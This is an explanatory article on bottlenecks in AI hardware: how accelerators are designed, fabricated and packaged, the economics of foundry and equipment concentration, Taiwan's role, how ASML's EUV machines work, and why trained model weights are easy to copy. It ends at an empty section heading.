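# Semiconductor manufacturing bottlenecks in AI: chips, fabrication equipment and the security of trained model weights

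## What an AI chip and a trained model are made of

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) depends on two kinds of product, AI accelerators and trained models. An AI accelerator is a chip for matrix arithmetic (multiplying large tables of numbers), which AI systems perform in enormous quantity. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A trained model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a computer file of numbers. Developers use accelerators both to create that file and to run it.

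A few firms, mostly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, carry out the hardest steps in making accelerators. Because so few firms do this work, chips have become a matter of trade and security policy. Computer security has become part of the same subject because a trained model is easy to copy.

### From design to data centre

No company makes an accelerator by itself. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia (2026) describes a "fabless" strategy, in which it designs chips and pays other firms to fabricate, package, assemble and test them. Its Blackwell generation is convenient to follow through the factories because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a film of its manufacture during a presentation at a Taipei trade fair in May 2025. *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025) is a transcript of that presentation.

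Chip design begins with a specification of how much arithmetic the chip should do, how much memory it needs and how much power it may draw. Engineers then draw the circuit with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which simulates the chip, checks it for errors and prepares the physical layout. They license some ready-made blocks, such as processor cores, from other firms. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that engineers must qualify the software, the circuit libraries and the factory's process specifications together, so a designer cannot easily swap one for a rival's.

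The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The foundry builds many copies of the circuit at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 12 inches across. It prints the patterns with light, a process called lithography. According to *Semiconductor device manufacture*, from the engineers' association IEEE, the foundry coats the wafer with a light-sensitive polymer and shines ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned mask. Developing the polymer uncovers some areas of the wafer and leaves the rest protected. The foundry then etches the uncovered areas or implants atoms in them. A wafer of advanced logic chips may go through this cycle 80 or more times. The layers with the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, from machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

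Lithography is only part of the work. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), which represents American chip companies, told the US Department of Commerce that a wafer passes through 400 to 1,400 steps, depending on the product. Fabrication uses as many as 300 different materials and more than 50 types of equipment. An early defect wastes all later work on that part of the wafer. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing a process node and names it, for example, "5 nm" or "3 nm". The number once referred to the size of a transistor's gate but is now just a label.

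The foundry then tests the wafer and cuts it into separate chips, called dies. The share of dies that work is the yield. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, puts yields at advanced nodes at 50 to 85% in the *Methodology* for its tracking of accelerator parts, with lower yields for larger dies.

To become an accelerator, a working die must be packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic and feed it data quickly. Nvidia buys these stacks from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and from Micron of the United States. Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory on a dense layer of wiring called an interposer. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, for chip on wafer on substrate. In Nvidia's film, one interposer wafer holds 32 Blackwell dies and 128 HBM stacks. Since each Blackwell accelerator combines two dies, that wafer yields at most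 16 accelerators, each with eight stacks.

When packaging fails, the manufacturer loses good logic and good memory along with it. Epoch AI's formula for the number of logic wafers behind a given output therefore includes both kinds of loss:

logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Suppose a wafer holds enough dies for 30 accelerators, 70% of the dies work, and 95% of the assembled packages work. One wafer then yields about 20 accelerators, so a million accelerators take about 50,000 wafers. Raising the die yield to 80% would save roughly 6,000 wafers without a new factory.

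According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), memory made up about two-thirds of what the four leading American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) spent on accelerator components at the end of 2025. The logic die, which performs the computation, accounted for 13–14%.

The steps also take place far apart. TSMC's plant near Phoenix, Arizona, produced its first Blackwell wafer, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for completion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S.* A country with an advanced wafer factory may therefore still be unable to finish an accelerator at home.

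After packaging, a Taiwanese testing company runs each Blackwell chip in an oven at 125 degrees Celsius for several hours to expose weak parts before they reach customers. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn mount the remaining chips on boards with more than 10,000 other components, then slot the boards into trays and the trays into racks. One rack links 72 accelerators through 5,000 copper cables, contains 1.2 million components and weighs 1,800 kilograms.

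Racks are useful only inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on its component data lists network switches, host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery, the building and the land as data-centre costs outside its estimate of what the chips cost. Marciniak adds that a shortage of switches, optical parts or cooling equipment can delay computing capacity after the accelerators have arrived.

### How long it takes

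Epoch AI estimates that foundries make the logic dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before it ships. HBM must be available when packaging starts, so the buyer has to secure it at least 8 weeks before shipment.

Epoch AI uses the same packaging figure throughout its work, but its logic figure is 12 weeks in its FAQ and 10 in its methodology. The methodology's figure is shorter because it counts only from when the foundry has completed the wafer. Those 10 weeks cover one to four weeks of testing and cutting, then about eight of packaging, assembly and final tests.

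Fabricating a wafer takes another 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. With the 10 weeks that follow fabrication, an accelerator made with an advanced process takes 24 to 30 weeks, or about half a year, to go from blank silicon to shipment. This is consistent with figures for chips in general from ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, which gives an average of 12 weeks and upwards of six months for complicated chips.

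Production takes half a year, but customers can wait longer. Nvidia reports that it has faced lead times of more than 12 months for some supplies. Much of the extra time is presumably spent in the queue. Nvidia also reports that it has paid premiums and deposits to reserve capacity.

A new chip design adds its own delay. Nvidia shipped the first samples of Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in February 2026, according to *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* (Tom's Hardware). At the end of May, Nvidia (2026) announced in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Ramps Into Full Production* that full production was starting across more than 350 factories in 30 countries, with 150 partners in Taiwan alone. By mid-November, Vera Rubin racks were running at several cloud companies, according to *Nvidia Says Vera Rubin NVL72 Has Begun Shipping*, from the Chinese news site TMTPost (2026).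 Nvidia called this the fastest ramp in its history, though it took about nine months from the first samples.

### Training, inference and weights

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. For a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The network multiplies by numbers called parameters, or weights. The code that carries out the multiplications is short compared with the weights, and much of it is public. Anyone who has both the weights and the code has the working model.

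Training finds the weights, starting from random values. The training program feeds in a batch of text, compares the network's predictions with the tokens that followed, and calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next batch. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train the model further on tasks and graded answers.

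Inference is running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, a user supplies an input, and the network computes one token after another.

A common rule of thumb is that training a network with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, while inference takes about 2 × *N* per token. For a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens, training takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations. An accelerator that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 1,900 years, so a developer might use 20,000 of them for five weeks. Generating one token takes 2 × 10¹² operations, or two thousandths of a second at the same rate. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic for both training and inference but not the size of the weight file.

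The size of that file is a simple product:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte (1 TB). Developers can store each parameter at higher or lower precision, which makes the file larger or smaller. The table shows the resulting sizes for a trillion-parameter model. The last column is based on Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell accelerator with 288 gigabytes of HBM, and counts only the memory the weights occupy.

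| Precision | Bytes per parameter | File size | Time to copy at 1 gigabit per second | B300s needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 7 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 4 |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 2 |

The one-terabyte file takes 13 minutes to transfer over a connection ten times as fast, which is common in data centres. It also fits on a portable drive.

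Accelerators are physical objects that have to be shipped, powered and cooled, and each can be in only one place at a time. Outsiders can count them roughly. Epoch AI infers the number sold each quarter from company revenues, since the designers seldom publish unit figures. If a thief takes a rack, the owner can see that it is missing and may wait a year for a replacement. Trained weights, by contrast, are files that can be copied in hours at almost no cost, although producing them took an enormous amount of computing. The owner may not notice the theft because the original stays where it was, and recovering the stolen file would not undo the theft because the thief can make more copies.

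A copy of the model's weights is of little use without accelerators, and the number needed depends on the task. A handful can hold the model and answer a few people's questions. In the Taipei presentation, Huang showed a desk-side computer, powered from a wall socket, that he said could run a trillion-parameter model. Serving millions of people at once, or training a successor, takes far more chips than anyone could carry out of a building.

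### Shortage and concentration

The word "bottleneck" can refer to a shortage or to concentration, which are easy to confuse. A shortage exists when buyers want more than suppliers can deliver at the going price. Its signs are long lead times, rising prices and prepayments, and it ends when suppliers add capacity or demand falls. Concentration means that very few firms can do the work, and it can last for decades, through both gluts and shortages. A concentrated production step is a chokepoint when buyers also have no substitute for it.

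The chip shortage of 2021 was mainly of the first kind. The Semiconductor Industry Association attributed it to sharp swings in demand during the Covid-19 pandemic and to disrupted transport, at a time when chipmakers were producing more than before. The association was arguing against government allocation of chips, so it had a reason to stress demand. Still, concentration alone would not explain a shortage that affected the whole economy and included ordinary chips with many manufacturers.

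Epoch AI found that HBM was a tighter constraint on accelerator production in 2025 than advanced logic dies, even though three companies made HBM and TSMC made nearly all the logic dies. The four leading designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic capacity, and could get more by outbidding the makers of phone and computer chips. There were hardly any other HBM buyers to outbid, and all three suppliers were effectively sold out.

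Market share is a poor guide to a supplier's power. According to Marciniak, that power also depends on the cost of switching, the time a customer needs to qualify a new source, the size of inventories and the time it takes to build new capacity. A shortage of even a cheap chemical can stop a factory if the chemical must be extremely pure and only a few plants can make it. Four companies supply more than 90% of the purified silicon used to make wafers, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association.

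More capacity fixes a shortage, but it reduces concentration only if a new supplier builds it. TSMC expanded its CoWoS lines rapidly during 2025 and the packaging shortage eased, but almost all of that packaging still came from TSMC.

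## Chip design and manufacture narrow to a few firms, 1987 to 2022

Until the 1980s, a company that wanted to sell advanced chips usually needed its own factory, or fab. Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments designed and manufactured their own chips. A designer without a fab could rent spare capacity from one of these companies, but the fab's owner might sell competing chips and would serve its own products first when demand rose.

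TSMC removed that conflict of interest by manufacturing other companies' designs and selling no chips of its own. Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, founded it in 1987 with money from the Taiwanese government and the Dutch company Philips. Designers could now pay per wafer instead of bearing the fixed cost of owning a fab, according to *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics. Thousands of specialised design companies followed, including Nvidia. According to Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), companies without fabs accounted for a quarter of world chip sales by 2015, and foundries had about a third of world production capacity.

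The split also required a reliable way to hand a design from one company to another. Design programs came to use common languages, and foundries began to supply process design kits. These kits describe a particular manufacturing process to the designer's software, including how closely two wires may run and how a transistor of a given size will behave. Designers can work from the kit without learning the foundry's manufacturing secrets.

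Chip designers cannot easily switch foundries. Designing one of the most advanced AI chips takes a year or longer, and a designer who switches has to repeat much of the work, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

### Why three manufacturers were left

In the late 1960s an advanced fab cost a few million dollars. ICLE puts the cost in the low billions by the early 2000s and at $10–20 billion or more for a leading-edge fab in the United States today. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, a 2021 article, reports that fab costs rose 11% a year over 25 years, mostly because of lithography, or 13% a year when the cost of developing each process is included.

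| Period | Leading process node | Companies with a leading-edge logic fab | Cost of a new fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 130 nm | 25 | low billions of dollars |
| 2014–2016 | 16/14 nm | 4 | about $7 billion (2017 estimate for the next node) |
| 2020 | 10 nm and below | 3 | $10–20 billion or more (mid-2020s, United States) |

Chip sales grew by only about 5% a year between 1996 and 2016, too slowly for a typical manufacturer to keep up with costs that rose by 13%. The 2021 article uses a rough calculation to show how some could still afford new fabs because other companies had stopped building them. As the number of manufacturers fell from 25 to four, their average market share rose from 4% to 25%, or by about 14% a year. Added to market growth of 5%, that was more than enough to cover the rising costs.

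This can't go on for long, since a company's share cannot exceed 100%. The article calculated that, if the trends of the time continued, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer sometime between 2026 and 2032, and gave this as a reason to expect the trends to break. One of them did, when demand for AI chips made the market grow much faster than 5%. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 41% higher in dollars than a year earlier, Market Business News reports, and the company spent $40.6 billion on fabs, equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of the year.

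High fixed costs favour companies that can keep their fabs full. Suppose a $20 billion fab has a useful life of five years and can process 30,000 wafers a month. At full capacity, the building and machines cost about $11,000 per wafer, before materials and wages. At half capacity, they cost about $22,000. A foundry with many customers, such as TSMC with more than 500, is more likely to stay full, because a bad year for phones may be a good one for servers.

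Higher volume also helps manufacturers improve yields, the share of chips that work. A new process starts with poor yields, and engineers raise them by tracing defects to particular steps, so more wafers give them more evidence. TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) relays reports that yields on Intel's newest process, 18A, rose from 65% to as much as 85%, which would mean up to about 30% more working chips from the same number of wafers.

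TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, names customers' trust as a core advantage, alongside technology and manufacturing skill, in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026). Wei has an interest in saying so, and trust is hard to measure. But customers need to trust their foundry because they give it the complete layout of an unreleased product and then depend on it for deliveries. Samsung and Intel also make chips for outside customers, but they sell chips that compete with some of those customers' products.

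The other manufacturers dropped out at successive nodes. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, abandoned its next node in 2018. Intel continued but lost its lead. Flamm writes that Intel had introduced a new node about every two years until 14 nm in 2014, and that its 10 nm products were then delayed until late 2018 at the earliest. TSMC, meanwhile, invested early in EUV.

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, found that Intel, TSMC and Samsung controlled virtually all the world's capacity for logic chips at 10 nm and below. TSMC alone had 54% of the logic foundry market, and a larger share at the leading edge. The most advanced Chinese foundry, SMIC, had reached 14 nm with a capacity of 6,000 wafers a month.

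ICLE argues that this concentration is a sign of efficiency and that competition remains fierce, because the leader can fall behind at each new node. Intel's decline supports that view. Its recovery may too, since Intel is reportedly moving production of one of its main processors from TSMC back to its own fabs, according to TrendForce. Still, the number of competitors fell from 25 to three in less than 20 years, so a customer unhappy with the leader has at most two alternatives.

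### The designers and their software

Design became expensive too. Flamm cites estimates that an advanced system chip cost under $30 million to design at the 90 nm node in 2004, $170 million at 32/28 nm in 2010 and $270 million at 16/14 nm in 2014. Recovering $270 million adds $27 to the price of each chip if a company sells ten million, but $27,000 if it sells 10,000. The cost per transistor also stopped falling at 28 nm, according to Shilov in *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20/22 nm node and kept their graphics chips on 28 nm for five years.

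All these designers depend on much the same software. Engineers drew circuits by hand until the 1970s, when chips had few components. A modern chip has billions, and nobody can design one without electronic design automation (EDA) software. Three companies dominate the business: the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics, an American company that Germany's Siemens bought in 2017.

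A newcomer to chip design software would need good code and the foundries' cooperation, because its programs have to work with the foundries' design kits. It would also need customers willing to risk a chip worth hundreds of millions of dollars on untested tools. Khan and colleagues attribute 96% of the market to American companies, a figure that must include Siemens's American business. Yet design software contributes only 1.5% of the value added in the chip supply chain.

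Nvidia became the leading designer of AI accelerators with the graphics processing unit (GPU), which it had developed for video games. According to the 2021 article, a typical GPU runs at about a third of the clock speed of a typical central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in most computers. But it performs about 100 times as many calculations in parallel and often has five to ten times the memory bandwidth. Parallel calculation suits neural networks because their multiplications are largely independent of one another. In 2017 Nvidia estimated that one well-known image-recognition network trained more than 35 times as fast on a GPU.

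Programmers could use that speed because of CUDA, a programming system that Nvidia released in 2007 for general calculations on its GPUs. Researchers wrote their AI software on top of it, and Nvidia added libraries of routines tuned for each new chip. CUDA officially runs only on Nvidia's hardware, so a rival with an equally fast chip has to either persuade customers to rewrite and retest their programs or supply software that translates them.

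Networking gave Nvidia a further advantage. The thousands of accelerators that train a large model have to exchange results at every step, and slow connections leave expensive chips idle. Nvidia developed its own links between GPUs, called NVLink, and in 2020 it bought Mellanox, a maker of high-speed data-centre networks, for about $7 billion. It could then sell the chips, the connections and the software as one system.

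Analysts estimate that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration by an economist at the State University of New York. Akimitsu doesn't name the firm, but only Nvidia fits. The study also doesn't specify whether the estimate includes the chips that cloud companies make for themselves.

Google began using its first TPU in its data centres in 2015. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs the same year and later introduced two accelerators, Inferentia for inference and Trainium for training. Slower CPU progress helps to explain the timing. According to the 2021 article, when CPUs improved by 48% a year, a company could wait for a faster one. A specialised chip with a 100-fold advantage over a CPU paid off only if the company needed about 83,000 of them, and a chip with a twofold advantage only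 at about a million. Once CPU progress had slowed to 8% a year, those thresholds fell to 15,000 and 81,000. Google and Amazon run enough machines to reach such volumes. They also control the software on those machines, so they depend less on CUDA than most buyers do.

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium give the two companies an alternative to paying Nvidia's prices, but the chips depend on the same suppliers as Nvidia's GPUs. TSMC fabricates all of them, and all need HBM and advanced packaging from the same few companies. A new accelerator designer therefore increases competition in chip design but also adds to the demand for TSMC's capacity.

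### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of the squares of all the market shares, with each share as a percentage:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

If one company has the whole market, the index is 100² = 10,000, the maximum. If three companies have a third each, it is 3 × 33.3² ≈ 3,333. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so three unequal companies score higher than three equal ones. For example, shares of 57%, 22% and 21% give 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174.

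Akimitsu reports the same value for HBM, where the largest supplier has about 57% of the market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, and for HBM that number is 2.4. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The table shows some of Akimitsu's results as of July 2026. The gallium score uses the shares of countries, and the others use the shares of companies.

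| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Design software | 74% (top three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 57% (top company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

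Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises upstream, towards raw materials and away from the finished AI product. The use of AI models scores only about 1,150 for concentration. Competition authorities have paid most attention to models and cloud services, where they can block a merger, but they cannot create a second EUV manufacturer or regulate a Chinese refinery.

The rise is real but irregular. Design software comes before memory and packaging in the chain but scores lower than both. Copper mining, at the very start, scores 1,206, less than cloud services. Part of the apparent rise also comes from switching from counting companies to counting countries. The development of advanced AI models scores around 500 by company but more than 5,000 by country, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

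The index also depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu treats each production step as a separate market, arguing that a buyer cannot substitute anything else for it. This is hard to dispute for EUV but less clear for packaging, where the score depends on which rival methods count as equivalent to CoWoS, TSMC's name for its own method.

The index also doesn't distinguish the effect of a higher price from the effect of lost supply, which Akimitsu treats separately. For a small change in price, the effect on the cost of the product is

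percentage change in product cost ≈ input's share of the cost × percentage change in input price

If a material makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price adds 0.01% to that cost, and a tenfold increase adds only about 0.9%. But if the material becomes unavailable, production stops when inventories run out. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is one of these cheap but necessary inputs, and China has already restricted its export.

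Chip designers also depend heavily on design software, despite its small cost. Its HHI is among the lowest in the table, and a designer can in principle switch suppliers. But nearly all the suppliers are under American jurisdiction, so the US government can cut a designer off from all of those at once, a power that the company-level index doesn't measure.

### Taiwan and the Arizona fabs

The same distinction between companies and countries applies to TSMC, whose most advanced fabs are concentrated in Taiwan. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic manufacturing at 92%. This widely quoted figure comes from research published in 2021, before TSMC made any chips in Arizona, and it depends on how "leading-edge" is defined. Khan and colleagues considered Intel's 10 nm process competitive with TSMC's 7 nm, and including Intel's American fabs makes Taiwan's share smaller.

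TSMC's two newest nodes brought in about 41% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with 8% from 2 nm chips and 33% from 3 nm chips, according to the Japanese magazine Toyo Keizai. No TSMC fab outside Taiwan was yet producing either in volume.

Estimates of the cost of a conflict over Taiwan vary with what they include. Rhodium Group, a research firm, calculated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before any sanctions or military response. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a blockade would reduce world output by about 5% in its first year, and that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output. These totals include losses from disrupted trade and financial turmoil as well as from the loss of chips.

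Earthquakes have so far done much less damage. After the earthquake of April 2024, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, TSMC had most of its equipment running again within a day and put its loss at about NT$3 billion, or roughly $90 million. But the epicentre was off the east coast, and the main fabs are in the west. A fab that had to be rebuilt would be out of action for years. Wei estimates that construction takes two to three years and reaching mass production another one to two. Customers would suffer as well, because advanced logic chips are specific inputs and hard to replace. Akimitsu cites research on natural disasters by Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that losses spread from suppliers to customers mainly when the input had those qualities.

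TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 as a $12 billion project. In December 2022 it planned two fabs costing about $40 billion, with 4 nm production to start in 2024 and 3 nm in 2026. By July 2026 the commitment had grown to $265 billion and 12 facilities, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

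Only one of those facilities was making chips in December 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the state of the site:

- The first fab has produced 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024.
- TSMC finished the second building in 2025 and plans volume production of 3 nm chips there in the second half of 2027, about a year later than it announced in 2022.
- The third fab should make 2 nm and more advanced chips by the end of the decade.
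- TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on December 4 and gave no production date.
- The first packaging plant is in early construction.

Yields at TSMC's first Arizona fab now match those in Taiwan, TrendForce reports, so American workers and suppliers can support the process. The fab also contributes to TSMC's profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). But TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that building a fab in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan. That ratio covers construction but not the machines, which come from the same suppliers wherever TSMC builds. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later. It can afford this, since the margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026.

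When all the announced projects are complete, Arizona should have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond. That would be a substantial reserve in an emergency, but most of the rest would still be in Taiwan. Until the packaging plant opens, accelerator chips made in Arizona must also go to Taiwan for packaging. As of late 2026, the Arizona site protects American customers against the loss of some production at 4 nm but does little for buyers of the newest accelerators.

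Many Taiwanese would not want much more advanced chipmaking to move abroad. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2001 book with that title, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. The argument is that an attack would deprive China of chips its own industry needs, and that capturing the fabs would not help because they depend on foreign machines, spare parts, chemicals and engineers. Other countries, above all the United States, also have a strong economic reason to prevent an attack. On this view, each advanced fab that opens abroad gives them a little less reason to defend Taiwan.

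The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan also puts everyone who buys the chips at risk. It deters a Chinese attack only if China's leaders weigh economic losses heavily, which they might not do in a dispute about sovereignty. The deterrent weakens if China gets fewer of Taiwan's advanced chips, because China then has less to lose than its rivals do. Deterrence also cannot prevent an earthquake, a power failure or a collision at sea that escalates.

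The two arguments are compatible, since the concentration may well make an attack less likely while making any interruption far more costly. Taiwan gets most of the benefit and customers around the world carry most of the risk, which helps to explain why the United States has pressed for more fabs at home. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade agreement providing for $250 billion of direct investment in the United States by Taiwanese companies. Even so, by Wei's construction times, a fab begun in 2026 will not reach mass production before about 2029.

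## How ASML became the only maker of EUV machines, 1997 to 2019

TSMC, Samsung and Intel print the finest layers of their logic chips with EUV light, and the memory makers SK Hynix and Micron use it too. All five buy their EUV machines from ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. The electronics company Philips and the chip equipment maker ASM International founded ASML in 1984. ASML's first product failed and the company nearly collapsed in 1988, according to Hacker's *How ASML took over the world*. In the mid-1990s the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon still led the lithography market.

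### What limits the size of a printed pattern

Chip patterns consist largely of repeated lines. The distance from one line to the next is the pitch, and half the pitch is roughly the width of a line. The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus onto the wafer. Fine patterns scatter light at wide angles, and optics that miss this light cannot reproduce the pattern. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process, including the illumination, the mask and the light-sensitive coating. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical lower limit of k₁. Chipmakers get close to this limit by shaping the light before it reaches the mask and by using software to distort the pattern on the mask so that it prints correctly.

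A k₁ of 0.3 gives these results for the three most advanced kinds of machine, of which the first uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light:

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

Even with the process factor k1 at its physical limit of 0.25, DUV immersion machines cannot print a half-pitch below about 36 nm in one exposure. Chips sold as "3 nm" are made with EUV machines, which can print a half-pitch down to about 12 nm in one exposure.

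Immersion machines have a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The numerical aperture equals the refractive index of the material above the wafer multiplied by the sine of the widest angle at which light arrives. A sine cannot exceed 1 and the index of air is 1, so the numerical aperture of a machine that works in air must stay below 1. Water has an index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, which lets DUV immersion machines reach 1.35.

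### Finer patterns from repeated exposures

A fab can print patterns finer than the limit for one exposure by splitting them across several exposures. In double patterning, it prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the lines in between with another mask. Each exposure stays within the 43 nm limit, but the finished pattern has a half-pitch of about 21 nm. Another method deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then removes the line, leaving two narrow lines in its place. Doing this twice gives a half-pitch of about 11 nm, slightly finer than a single EUV exposure can print.

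Chipmakers have used these techniques on a large scale. TSMC's first 7 nm process, in 2018, used no EUV. But every extra exposure needs its own mask, more chemicals and more machine time. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites ASML's estimate that a 7 nm chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. Hacker writes that a 5 nm chip might take up to 100 steps without EUV.

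Extra steps also reduce yield, because each one can add a defect or print its lines slightly out of place. If, for illustration, each lithography step ruined 0.5% of the dies, about 96% would survive nine steps but only 84% would survive 34. The step counts come from ASML, which sells EUV machines, so they may favor EUV. Still, chipmakers that could already make 7 nm chips with DUV later bought EUV machines, which suggests that the savings were real.

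DUV machines still print most of the layers in a chip, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, and fabs reserve EUV for the finest ones. Some of those layers have since become too fine for a single EUV exposure. Malik reports in *The Future Of EUV* that Intel found High-NA EUV could cut the exposures from three to one. ASML expects chipmakers to start using High-NA machines in volume production in 2027.

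### Inside an EUV machine

An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in 40 containers. Almost everything, including air and glass, absorbs the 13.5 nm light that EUV machines use, so engineers could not adapt a DUV machine. They had to develop a new light source, optics, masks and chemicals.

No lamp or laser produces enough light at this wavelength. ASML's source instead fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometres across. A weak pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a much stronger pulse turns the disc into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. Electrically charged tin atoms in the plasma emit strongly in a narrow band around 13.5 nm, which the available mirrors reflect, as *Characterization of 1- and 2-μm-wavelength laser-produced microdroplet-tin plasma for generating extreme-ultraviolet light* (2020) explains.

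The source was hard to build because it wastes most of its energy. In simulations from *Influence of CO2-laser pulse parameters on 13.5 nm extreme ultraviolet emission features* (2021), at most about 4% of the laser's energy became usable EUV light. The carbon dioxide laser itself turns only a few per cent of its electricity into light. If it turns 3% into light, about 0.12% of the electricity ends up as EUV, and a source that emits 250 watts needs roughly 200 kilowatts. The explosions also spray tin onto the collector, the large mirror that gathers the light.

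From the collector, the light travels through a vacuum by way of more mirrors. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers, alternately molybdenum and silicon. Every boundary reflects a little light, and the spacing makes these reflections reinforce one another. Even so, a mirror reflects only 68–70% of the light, according to *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026). At 69% per mirror, the fraction left after *n* reflections is

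remaining light = 0.69ⁿ

The six mirrors that project the pattern onto the wafer pass on about 11% of the light they receive. After ten reflections, about 2% remains. Roughness on the mirrors would scatter some of that light and blur the pattern. If one of the mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be 1 millimetre tall, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*.

Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, recalls in Hofman's *Making EUV* (2022) that the vacuum also restricted which materials engineers could use and how they could clean them, because many materials give off gas in a vacuum.

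The mask, which carries the circuit pattern, also had to become a mirror. In a DUV machine, light passes through a transparent mask. An EUV mask starts as a blank with the same kind of layers as the other mirrors, and a pattern of absorbing material is then added on top. A microscopic flaw in the layers distorts the reflected light, and the machine prints the error on every chip. The lithographer Harry Levinson told the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering that a blank costs about $100,000, mainly because so few come out clean enough. The thin membranes that keep dust off the mask were fragile at first and blocked too much light.

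The light exposes a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, called resist. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a 193 nm photon, so the same energy arrives in one-fourteenth as many photons. Photons land at random, and the number that hit a small area typically varies by about the square root of the average. That is 37 photons, or under 3%, when the average is 1,400, but ten photons, or 10%, when the average is 100, which can be enough to break a line in the pattern or join two together. A fab can reduce the percentage variation by using more light, but each wafer then takes longer. Levinson adds that resist molecules are no longer small compared with the features they have to form.

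### The consortium of 1997

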